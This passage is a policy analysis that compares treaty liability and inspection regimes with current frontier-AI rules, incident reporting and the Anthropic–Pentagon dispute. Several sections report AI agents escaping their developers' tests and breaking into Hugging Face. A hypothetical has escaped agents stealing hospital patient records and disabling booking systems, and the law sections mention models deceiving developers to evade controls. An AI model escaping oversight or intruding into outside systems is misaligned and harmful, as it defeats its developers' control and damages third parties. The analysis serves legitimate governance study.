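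The tribunal's eleven-judge Seabed Disputes Chamber replied unanimously in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). A sponsoring state must take reasonable care to ensure that its contractor keeps the rules, which is again the duty of due diligence. The state also has some duties that do not depend on the contractor's conduct, such as helping the ISA to control mining, taking precautions when the science is uncertain and giving victims a way to claim compensation.

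The judges held that a government must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures to meet its duty of care, and that a private agreement with the company is not enough. This is partly because outsiders may never see a contract and could not rely on it against the state. By this standard, a government that only collected safety promises from AI laboratories would fall short, even if the promises were good.

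Both kinds of duty apply equally to developed and developing states unless a particular rule provides otherwise, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011). The judges warned that if developing states were held to a lower standard, companies might register in whichever country had the weakest rules, as shipowners do.

The chamber treated the liability of the company and the state separately. The contractor pays for damage from its own wrongful acts. The sponsoring state pays only if it failed in its own duty and the claimant proves that this failure caused damage. If a contractor breaks the rules and does $900 million of damage but has only $200 million in assets and insurance, it cannot cover the other $700 million, and the state owes none of that unless its own failure caused damage.

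| Sponsoring state's conduct | Contractor pays | State pays | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had good laws and enforced them | $200 million | Nothing | $700 million |
| It was careless, and this caused the damage | $200 million | $700 million | Nothing |
| It was careless, but care would not have prevented the damage | $200 million | Nothing | $700 million |

Some governments argued that the sponsor should cover whatever the contractor could not. The chamber found no basis for this in the convention or in customary law, and accepted that a gap in liability could result. It suggested that the ISA set up a trust fund to fill it.

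The chamber's rule gives states a strong reason to pass good laws, because doing so can protect them from liability. It also makes sponsorship possible for a country like Nauru, which could never sponsor anyone if it had to guarantee the whole bill. But victims are worse off when the state has been careful than when it has been careless, although the damage is the same. The nuclear treaties avoid this result by adding public money whether or not the government was at fault. They also cap total compensation, as the chamber noted, whereas a seabed contractor owes the full amount of the damage but may not have the money to pay it.

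More than fifteen years after the opinion, the fund has not been set up, though draft rules for commercial mining would create an Environmental Compensation Fund. Wang, Wang and Pan, in *Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area*, see significant progress in the latest text compared with the 2019 draft. But basic points are still in square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed. In the draft reproduced in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Comments on the draft exploitation regulations* (2025), the brackets cover whether the fund is a "last resort" and whether it pays only for unlawful damage. A separate set of comments from The Pew Charitable Trusts, also titled *Comments on the draft exploitation regulations* (2025), reproduces another part of the draft, which leaves open what contractors would contribute and when. In July 2026 the ISA's Council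 agreed on a roadmap for the work remaining before it can adopt the rules, according to the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS). Commercial mining has not begun, so the lack of a fund has not yet left anyone without compensation.

One company may have found a way round this system. Subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explore the Area under ISA contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. But the United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and an American statute of 1980 lets its government license mining in international waters. The company has applied under that statute for a licence to explore and a permit to mine, and expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). On 30 September conservation groups sued the American agency that had certified the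 exploration application. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), they allege that the agency broke American law by withholding documents the public had a right to see, including studies of the effects. If the agency approves the permit, the company could mine without an ISA contract, and the division of duties that the judges worked out in 2011 would not protect anyone harmed by the mining.

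### A Security Council order to legislate

Each of these treaties binds only the states that join it. But UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to legislate against private weapons-making. The investigation of a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had just shown how much private suppliers could do. A Malaysian engineering company had made thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya's secret weapons programme, and said it had not known their purpose.

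The resolution requires states to outlaw private weapons programmes, account for dangerous materials, guard them, and control their export. It leaves the wording of the laws to each government. It therefore resembles Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but without the convention's declarations and inspectors.

Before the Security Council voted on Resolution 1540 in 2004, several governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the whole world, but the Council adopted the resolution unanimously. A committee collects national reports, records which measures each state has taken and matches countries that need help with those that offer it. By 2022 all but a handful of the UN's 193 members had reported at least once. This shows that the Council can make nearly every government look at its own laws, which few treaties achieve. The reports are weak evidence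 that the laws work, since the committee has no inspectors and relies mostly on what governments tell it. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010.

In 2004 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council did not veto Resolution 1540 because none of them wanted terrorists to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and because the resolution left their own arsenals alone. A similar resolution on AI could cover countries that will never host a frontier laboratory but might host a stolen model.

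### The treaties side by side

| System | Who has the first duty | Who supervises | Who inspects internationally | Who pays | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | The state, which must pass the ban on to companies | National Authority | OPCW | Member states for industrial inspections; the owner state for destroying weapons | Missing national laws; governments that cheat |
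| Nuclear safety | Plant operator | National regulator | Nobody, except by invitation | Operator, then public or shared industry funds | Weak regulators; damage above the limits |
| Nuclear safeguards | The state, using the operator's records | The state's accounting system | IAEA | Mainly IAEA member states | The nuclear powers' weapons; states that withdraw |
| Space | The state | The state that authorises the activity | Nobody | Launching state, which may recover money from the company | Outside checks on the state's supervision |
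| Deep seabed | Contractor | Sponsoring state and the ISA | ISA | Contractor, or a careless sponsor for damage it caused | Unpaid damage after a careful state's contractor fails; states outside the treaty |
| Resolution 1540 | The state | The state, reporting to a UN committee | Nobody | Each state, sometimes with foreign aid | Laws that exist but go unenforced |

Under treaties on nuclear safety and seabed mining, the company has the first duty because it runs a lawful business and knows the site best. The state has the first duty under treaties meant to prevent weapons from existing. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, since the same model can be a product and a weapon. This is a reason to give the laboratory the first duty for how it trains and tests models, and the state the first duty for preventing what must never happen.

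The nuclear system is the best at compensating victims, because someone has to pay even when nobody was at fault. The chemical system has the inspections that cover the most private industry. No treaty discussed here combines the two, so governments that wanted both for AI would have to borrow inspections from the chemical system and compensation from the nuclear one.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

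Frontier AI has very few developers, whereas the OPCW has to choose which of thousands of factories to inspect. Inspectors could be at every laboratory permanently, so random selection would be unnecessary. But one laboratory's refusal would matter far more than one factory's. Sharing the cost would also be harder. The owners of more than 90 reactors back the American nuclear pool of $16 billion. If six laboratories had to provide the same sum, each would owe about $2.7 billion, and the pool would be weakest if a disaster bankrupted one of its largest members.

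Companies also know more about AI than governments do. Governments ran the first reactors, space rockets and nerve-gas factories, so their own scientists could advise them when they wrote the rules. In AI, the companies have the experts and the unreleased models. Until recently, as Belfield points out, governments learned of a new frontier model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. They could not have listed dangerous models as they listed dangerous chemicals, because a model's abilities are often discovered only after training. The chemical lists have also been slow to change. The first additions to Schedule 1 took effect in 2020, two years after attackers in Salisbury used a nerve agent from a family missing from it. A list that slow would be useless for AI models, so a laboratory's duty to tell its government what it has found would matter more than a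 chemical company's duty to declare its tonnage.

A further difficulty is that the stock check in the formula above would not detect the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, leaves a shortfall that inspectors can notice. The theft of weights is also hard to reverse. OPCW inspectors can watch a state burn its nerve gas and be confident that the gas has gone, but when a company deletes stolen weights in front of an inspector, other copies may still exist. Belfield reported that in 2024 no AI company reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The third level would probably stop cybercriminals or a disloyal employee. An AI treaty would therefore have to put preventing theft ahead of counting stocks.

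AI has no settled equivalent of the tonne. Most treaty proposals use the amount of computation needed to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single additions or multiplications). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed and enacted thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. By Belfield's figures, training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic for a page, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ would have covered GPT-4, but the 10²⁶ threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which Trump has since revoked, would not have.

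Even an agreed computing threshold would soon go out of date, because better training methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. The danger of thirty tonnes of triethanolamine does not change from year to year. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would revise the computing threshold as often as every couple of months. Tests of a model's abilities measure the danger more directly, but small changes in a question's wording can alter the result, and a good score on biology questions does not prove that a model could help a novice make a weapon. British government testers said in 2024 that such tests could not yet certify a system as safe. By contrast, the inspectors at the imaginary chemical plant needed only the company's records, some samples and an agreed threshold.

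## Where do current AI rules overlap, and what do they leave uncovered?

No treaty limits frontier models, so laboratories' duties at the end of 2026 come from national and regional laws and from promises they have made to governments. Most of these rules require a laboratory to test, publish or report something, but hardly any define when it must stop.

### From promises in Seoul to laws

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and specify in them which risks they would find intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Lawmakers in several places have since made publishing these frameworks compulsory, but none has set a level of capability at which a company must stop.

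The European Union's AI Act is the strictest law. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer may try to rebut this. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model.

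A code of practice adds the details, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that it binds only the companies that sign it. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories promise not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself what is acceptable. This promise is close to the Seoul one.

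The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI convention that would require governments to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and no state had ratified it by the summer of 2026. Schwab and colleagues left it out of their study because it mentions neither loss of control over AI nor help with weapons of mass destruction.

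California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because the law makes a company follow its own framework, a written promise to stop becomes enforceable in California. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

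New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. An earlier version would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

No federal statute regulates frontier models. A presidential order of June 2026 provides for government testing before release, but only if the company agrees. Amodei argued that month that the testing should be mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company can legally refuse, but it might reasonably think this unwise after the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

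On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the accord. The first is monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

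Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against. No law requires the companies to meet either date, though regulators might act against one that falsely told customers it had an auditor.

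China has no single AI law. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists its targeted rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, chatbots that imitate people, and agents. The most important are the Interim Measures of 2023, which cover generative AI offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory in Hangzhou could train a frontier model and use it internally without being covered. Chinese officials have other ways to influence a laboratory, but no published rule requires them to use them.

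### Seven decisions and who has a duty

| Decision | Who has an enforceable duty | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Developer in the EU market: notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Ask permission, or wait |
| Internal deployment | Large developer in California: follow its own framework and send the state risk summaries | Let an outsider test the model first |
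| Release | Developer: test and reduce risks (EU), publish a report (California), assess security for some public services (China) | Obtain a licence in the US or the EU |
| Incident report | Developer: EU and California now, New York from January 2027 | Report a near miss |
| Military use | The state, under the law of war | Follow the civilian AI laws |
| Open weights | Developer: the same duties as for any other release | Control what others do with the copies |
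| Compensation | A careless developer, or in the EU the maker of a defective product | Pay if it was careful, or carry insurance |

Duties are most limited in the first two rows of the table, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before release. No state has an enforceable duty to stop a training run, and the table lists no international organisations.

EU rules leave a gap for models with open weights. The AI Act exempts most open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so the original developer of such a model has full duties up to publication. Anyone can then download the weights and train the safeguards out of them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,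 that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing safeguards can take less than a thousandth of that, so the person who made the model dangerous would have none of the developer's duties under the Act.

### Does the research exemption cover testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market, so it may not cover the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed, which happened during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was looking into the break-ins, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered them.

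Yam News' *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (2026) reports two views on whether the EU AI Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the Act very clearly does not cover development and testing. An unnamed Commission official agrees that the Commission would not intervene in the test itself, but says the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official considers this condition met because Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

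Scannell seems to have the better argument about models that have never been on sale. The exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, not on where the harm occurs. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an escape is not planned. The exemption is much weaker for a model that customers can already buy.

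The Commission may also be able to act despite the research exemption. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could therefore treat an escape as evidence of a poor risk assessment. According to Yam News, Bloomberg reported that the exemption might not protect the companies in that case. This argument is strongest against a company that already sells such models, as both of these companies do.

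OpenAI and Anthropic have each answered two sets of questions from the European Commission. The second set asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and what each company had changed in its risk assessments. The Commission has not published the numbers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December. The Commission has not found either company in breach.

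If Scannell is right, EU law will apply when a developer sells a model, but not during the earlier weeks when it first discovers what the model can do. It is also unclear how far the Act covers internal use, because its preamble says that a developer's duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only does AI research might qualify for this exemption, at least while it remains under the developer's control.

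### Soldiers and government laboratories

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A laboratory that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry therefore keeps its EU duties for the public version, while a version that only the ministry uses falls outside the Act. South Korea's AI law has a similar exclusion but leaves its exact extent to a presidential decree, and the Council of Europe convention also excludes national defence.

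Governments don't want to publish what their weapons can do, and some have internal rules. But a government can change those rules without asking anyone, and outsiders may never learn that it has.

If the US defence department trained its own frontier model with its own staff, the AI Act would not apply. California generally cannot regulate a federal department, which in any case has no sales revenue to count towards the $500 million threshold. The department has not signed the White House Accord. If the model escaped, that would count as an act of the United States, but training it would break no treaty. A government could therefore avoid almost every duty in the table by moving a project from a company to a ministry.

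### Who pays when an AI system does harm

In most countries a victim has to prove that the laboratory was careless, but may never see the test records that would show this. Computer-crime laws are little help, because they usually require intent, and a laboratory does not intend its agents to escape.

A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes some claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must show that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, and only for products that have reached the market. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it is a company and its loss occurred during a test. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

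Suppose escaped AI agents cost a hospital group €40 million, although the laboratory had followed the best known practice. The group would probably recover nothing, the result the judges accepted for the deep seabed. If the laboratory had been careless but had only €10 million left, the group would still lose €30 million, because none of the AI laws described here requires a developer to carry insurance. The largest laboratories could pay €40 million, so the lack of an insurance requirement matters more for small developers and for much larger disasters.

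### One escape and six reports

The rules overlap most in incident reporting. In a hypothetical case, an American laboratory discovers at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 that agents from a model under test have broken into a German hospital group and an Indian software company. The agents have copied patient records and shut down the hospitals' booking system, but nobody is hurt. For simplicity, both victims are assumed to notice at the same moment.

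| Who wants a report | Who must send it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| India's computer emergency team | The software company | Monday, 6 p.m. |
| Germany's cybersecurity agency | The hospital group | First warning by noon on Tuesday, fuller report by noon on Thursday |
| A German data-protection authority | The hospital group | Noon on Thursday |
| New York | The laboratory | Noon on Thursday, if the incident qualifies |
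| EU AI Office | The laboratory | Saturday, if it signed the code; otherwise "without undue delay" |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The laboratory | 16 March, if the incident qualifies |

The victims report first, and they know what has broken but probably not that an AI laboratory is responsible. The laboratory knows the cause but has the longest reporting deadlines. Six authorities could therefore spend most of the week on the same event while the German and Indian ones look for an ordinary criminal gang.

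A developer might not have to report an incident during a test to California. The state's law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Deception by a model to get round its developer's controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's definitions are similar. If somebody were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, however, the developer would have to tell California within 24 hours. If the research exemption covers the test, the AI Office might not be entitled to a report.

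The authorities may also make different demands. The data-protection authority would probably tell the laboratory to delete the stolen patient records, while a court in California might order it to keep them as evidence. OpenAI already faces similar attention from two authorities, with questions from the AI Office and a lawsuit from California's attorney general over its agents' escapes. In the March example, no one has a duty to combine the six reports, and Schwab and colleagues found no institution with that task in any of the jurisdictions they studied.

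### What countries without frontier laboratories have done

Schwab and colleagues studied 20 "AI middle powers", places that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence, to distinguish countries with no rule from those nobody had checked.

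The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions. Only 85 of these (22%) are binding and in force, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of them. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

Binding law is scarcest where it would matter most for restraint. Of 136 provisions on evaluating models, six are binding, and two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, but the paper itself counts the one in South Korea. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern what people do with AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. More than half of the prohibitions do not specify who should notice a breach. Only three provisions on incident reporting set both a deadline and a penalty, two of them in EU law and one in rules for Brazil's courts.

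The EU and South Korea, the two jurisdictions that bind developers, set different thresholds. The EU's is 10²⁵ FLOP. South Korea's is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model would therefore have duties of this kind in the EU but not in South Korea.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They chose the sample deliberately, so the percentages do not represent AI rules worldwide, and they left out the United States, China and all military rules. They based their four categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. They recorded what the texts require, not what happens in practice. Japan has no binding provision in the dataset, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

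The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published a broader comparison in November 2026. It assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, on 22 indicators of how ready they are to govern frontier AI. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions from public information up to 31 August and used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. They counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not rank the countries overall.

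| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and recovering from them | About 40% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Saying who is responsible for what | About a quarter |
| Limiting how companies deploy AI | About a fifth |

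The fifth row, which covers the separate duties of developers, providers, users and regulators, is the closest either study comes to measuring how well countries divide responsibility. Its low figure agrees with what Schwab and colleagues found by a different method. The high figures are harder to interpret because the conference counts what companies and researchers do as well as what governments require. A country can therefore score well on testing because its laboratories publish test results voluntarily. The conference also left out military AI, so neither study shows whether defence ministries restrain themselves.

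### What Amodei's five principles would change

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets them out in detail.

1. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would have to test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
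3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a compulsory waiting period like the one Anthropic has adopted.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle would change the table of decisions the most. It would let the US government stop a training run or an internal deployment, which no government can do under the AI laws described above. The first would extend reporting to the start of training, and the third would require every company to grant the access that Anthropic now grants voluntarily. The fourth deals with the use of new models for AI research, which no current law restricts. The fifth would need an agreed way to measure capability, which OpenAI and Anthropic have only started to discuss.

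The second principle would only partly cover open weights, because the government could block their publication but could do nothing about copies already in circulation. The principles do not cover a government's own military projects, and they would not bind a laboratory in China, which Amodei hopes to slow with export controls and better protection against theft.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the new law. This keeps pressure on careless companies but would still leave some victims unpaid. The hospital group that lost €40 million would recover nothing if the laboratory had taken reasonable care.

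Anthropic, Amodei's company, already does some of what he wants the law to require, so complying with a statute would cost it less than it would cost some of its rivals. That is a reason to examine the details, but hardly a reason to reject rules that would also bind Anthropic. His main argument is that a single company's defection could endanger the public, and that voluntary promises cannot deal with this risk.

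The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

A federal law could also add to the overlaps. Amodei wants it mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had taken a slightly different position, accepting that Congress might override state laws on the same subject if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's newer position because states would otherwise be unable to respond if the federal rules proved too weak. But under that position, the laboratory in the March example would have to report to the federal government as well as to New York and California. Congress could avoid some of this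 duplication without overriding state laws. California's law already lets its emergency office accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, though no such rule exists yet.

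## Who decides when a laboratory and its government disagree about restraint?

Amodei wants Congress to let the government block dangerous models, even though the same government cut off his company in February 2026 for being too restrictive. In 2026 American officials tried to make a laboratory loosen its limits and resisted a slowdown that several laboratories had asked for, although most AI laws are written as if the state will be the stricter party.

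### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The armed forces had looser terms than Anthropic's ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not see what the Department of War (the administration's name for the defence department since September 2025) asked the model to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

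The department accepted these limits for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei thought that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably. His main objection to mass surveillance was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to cover.

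On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

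Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation is dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had described Anthropic as a hostile party, told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

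### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The older one, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit that description. By then the government had stopped disputing that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

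The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September under a 2018 statute. The statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to allow, so neither requires a bad motive. What counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority also held that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, not from its speech, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports.

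Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the 2018 law for deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, shares her worry. It is hard to see where the majority's reading would stop, since it could also cover a firm that enforces a 500-user limit in a software licence.

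| Government's response to the refusal | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Buy AI from another company | Lawful | Not disputed |
| Keep Claude out of defence systems as a supply chain risk | Unlawful under the 2010 statute | Lawful under the 2018 statute |
| Order every federal agency to stop using Claude | Unlawful | Not decided |
| Forbid military contractors any dealings with Anthropic | Unlawful | Not decided |

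On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The result may matter more to other suppliers than to the Pentagon, which had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

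At the hearing in May, two of the judges stressed how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had made much the same point in arguing that Claude should not control weapons. Unpredictability is a good reason for the department to be careful about any model, so it is a poor reason to single out the supplier that had warned about it.

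The department had a stronger complaint about how exceptions would be granted. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. No army could accept that in the middle of an operation. When a contract fixes the limits, commanders know beforehand what they are buying and can buy something else, but if the company can waive the limits case by case, one of its executives joins the chain of command. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

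### A slowdown that the White House did not want

In September the laboratories were asking a reluctant government to act. Trump resisted calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk for more oversight (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Bessent had said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, and the White House Accord signed at the end of the month was voluntary.

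A company could still slow down alone, but only the government could force an unwilling rival to stop or protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust claims.

David Sacks ignored this difference when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The dare is a reasonable test of one company's sincerity, but a worse test of several companies together, because agreeing to slow down can expose them to lawsuits. Six days after the dare, consumers sued four companies over an alleged agreement of this kind.

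The companies replied partly with actions. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for legislation, and both companies later announced delays in training. Berkowitz reports that Altman had also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, because the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The companies give something up by these decisions, which is evidence against the view that their whole appeal was insincere. The decisions do not disprove regulatory capture, since a company can fear its own technology and still prefer rules that suit it.

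It is more useful to ask whom a rule would burden. California's heaviest duties fall on established companies, not start-ups. A licence for every developer, whatever its size, would do more to protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition. Compulsory embedded evaluators are somewhere in between. They would burden every frontier company, but Anthropic has already chosen to admit them.

### Why Karpf does not trust the executives

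Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic is ahead in the race that Amodei wants to slow. It has had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public, based on a potential market of $30 trillion. In Karpf's view, Amodei is not worried enough to delay that sale, all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise any of them that got in its way. He compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already be much tougher on the industry.

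Karpf and Sacks share the same suspicion, but Karpf wants the government to write and enforce the rules, while Sacks wanted the companies to show that they could manage without any. Karpf is right that a company should not write the standard by which others judge it. But he offers little help when the government does not want to regulate, as in September 2026, because the only restraint available then is the companies' own.

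The dispute with the Pentagon also counts against his claim that Anthropic will revise whatever gets in its way. The company gave up a large customer and, by its own estimate, risked several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 to keep two limits on how people use its models. This shows that it will lose money to keep such limits. It is weaker evidence that the company would slow development, because that would mean giving up its lead.

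### A government stricter than the companies

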